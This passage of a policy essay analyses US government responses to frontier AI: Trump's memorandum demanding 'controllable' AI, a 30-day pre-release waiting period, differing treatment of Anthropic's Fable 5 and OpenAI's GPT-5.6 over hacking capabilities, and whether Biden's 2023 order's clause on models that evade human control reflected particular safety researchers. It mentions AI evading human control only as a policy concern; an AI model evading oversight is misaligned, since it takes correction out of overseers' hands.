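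In a national security memorandum of 5 June, Trump told the security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. This may reflect concern about extinction, but military commanders without that concern would also want weapons that obey orders.

Cyber defence and rivalry with China are also separate motives, and they can favour different policies. Someone who cared only about staying ahead of China would have wanted no waiting period. If Chinese models catch up, officials' decision to keep or drop the 30-day waiting period would show which concern matters more to them.

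Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* offers a less principled explanation, that the order continues Trump's preference for broad personal discretion over ordinary rules. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive. The government's response also does not seem to have depended on capabilities alone. Anthropic got an abrupt order after launch, while OpenAI got a request beforehand and a release 13 days later. GPT-5.5, which by Anthropic's account could find the same flaws, stayed on sale throughout.

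Still, the model's capabilities led the government to restrict a company it was on good terms with. The capability explanation therefore fits the treatment of GPT-5.6 better than the treatment of Fable 5.

### What the 2026 tests can show about 2023

Trump's officials have no sympathy for effective altruism, yet they tested models for hacking once they were alarmed enough. The cyberattack tests in Biden's order are therefore weak evidence that its drafters feared extinction.

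But Biden signed his order in October 2023, two and a half years before Mythos. His officials had to act on a forecast, and many of the people making that forecast in detail came from AI safety research or from organisations that Open Philanthropy funded, such as RAND. Without them, the government might still have begun testing models, but only after one had alarmed officials. If so, the safety researchers mainly caused testing to start earlier.

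Trump's officials also inherited an institute, a staff of testers and working agreements with two leading companies. CAISI's researchers helped settle the dispute over Fable 5 by checking its safeguards. The 2026 response depended partly on what Biden's officials had built, so it is a poor guide to what an administration without those resources would have done.

The omissions are more useful as evidence. Officials hostile to effective altruism revived the interest in hacking, and Lutnick's list for CAISI kept biological and chemical weapons, but neither Lutnick nor Trump's order mentioned models that evade human control. We would expect this if the clause on such models in Biden's order had depended on particular people who worried about them. The evidence is only modest, because Trump's order was about cybersecurity from the start and its drafters had little reason to raise other dangers.
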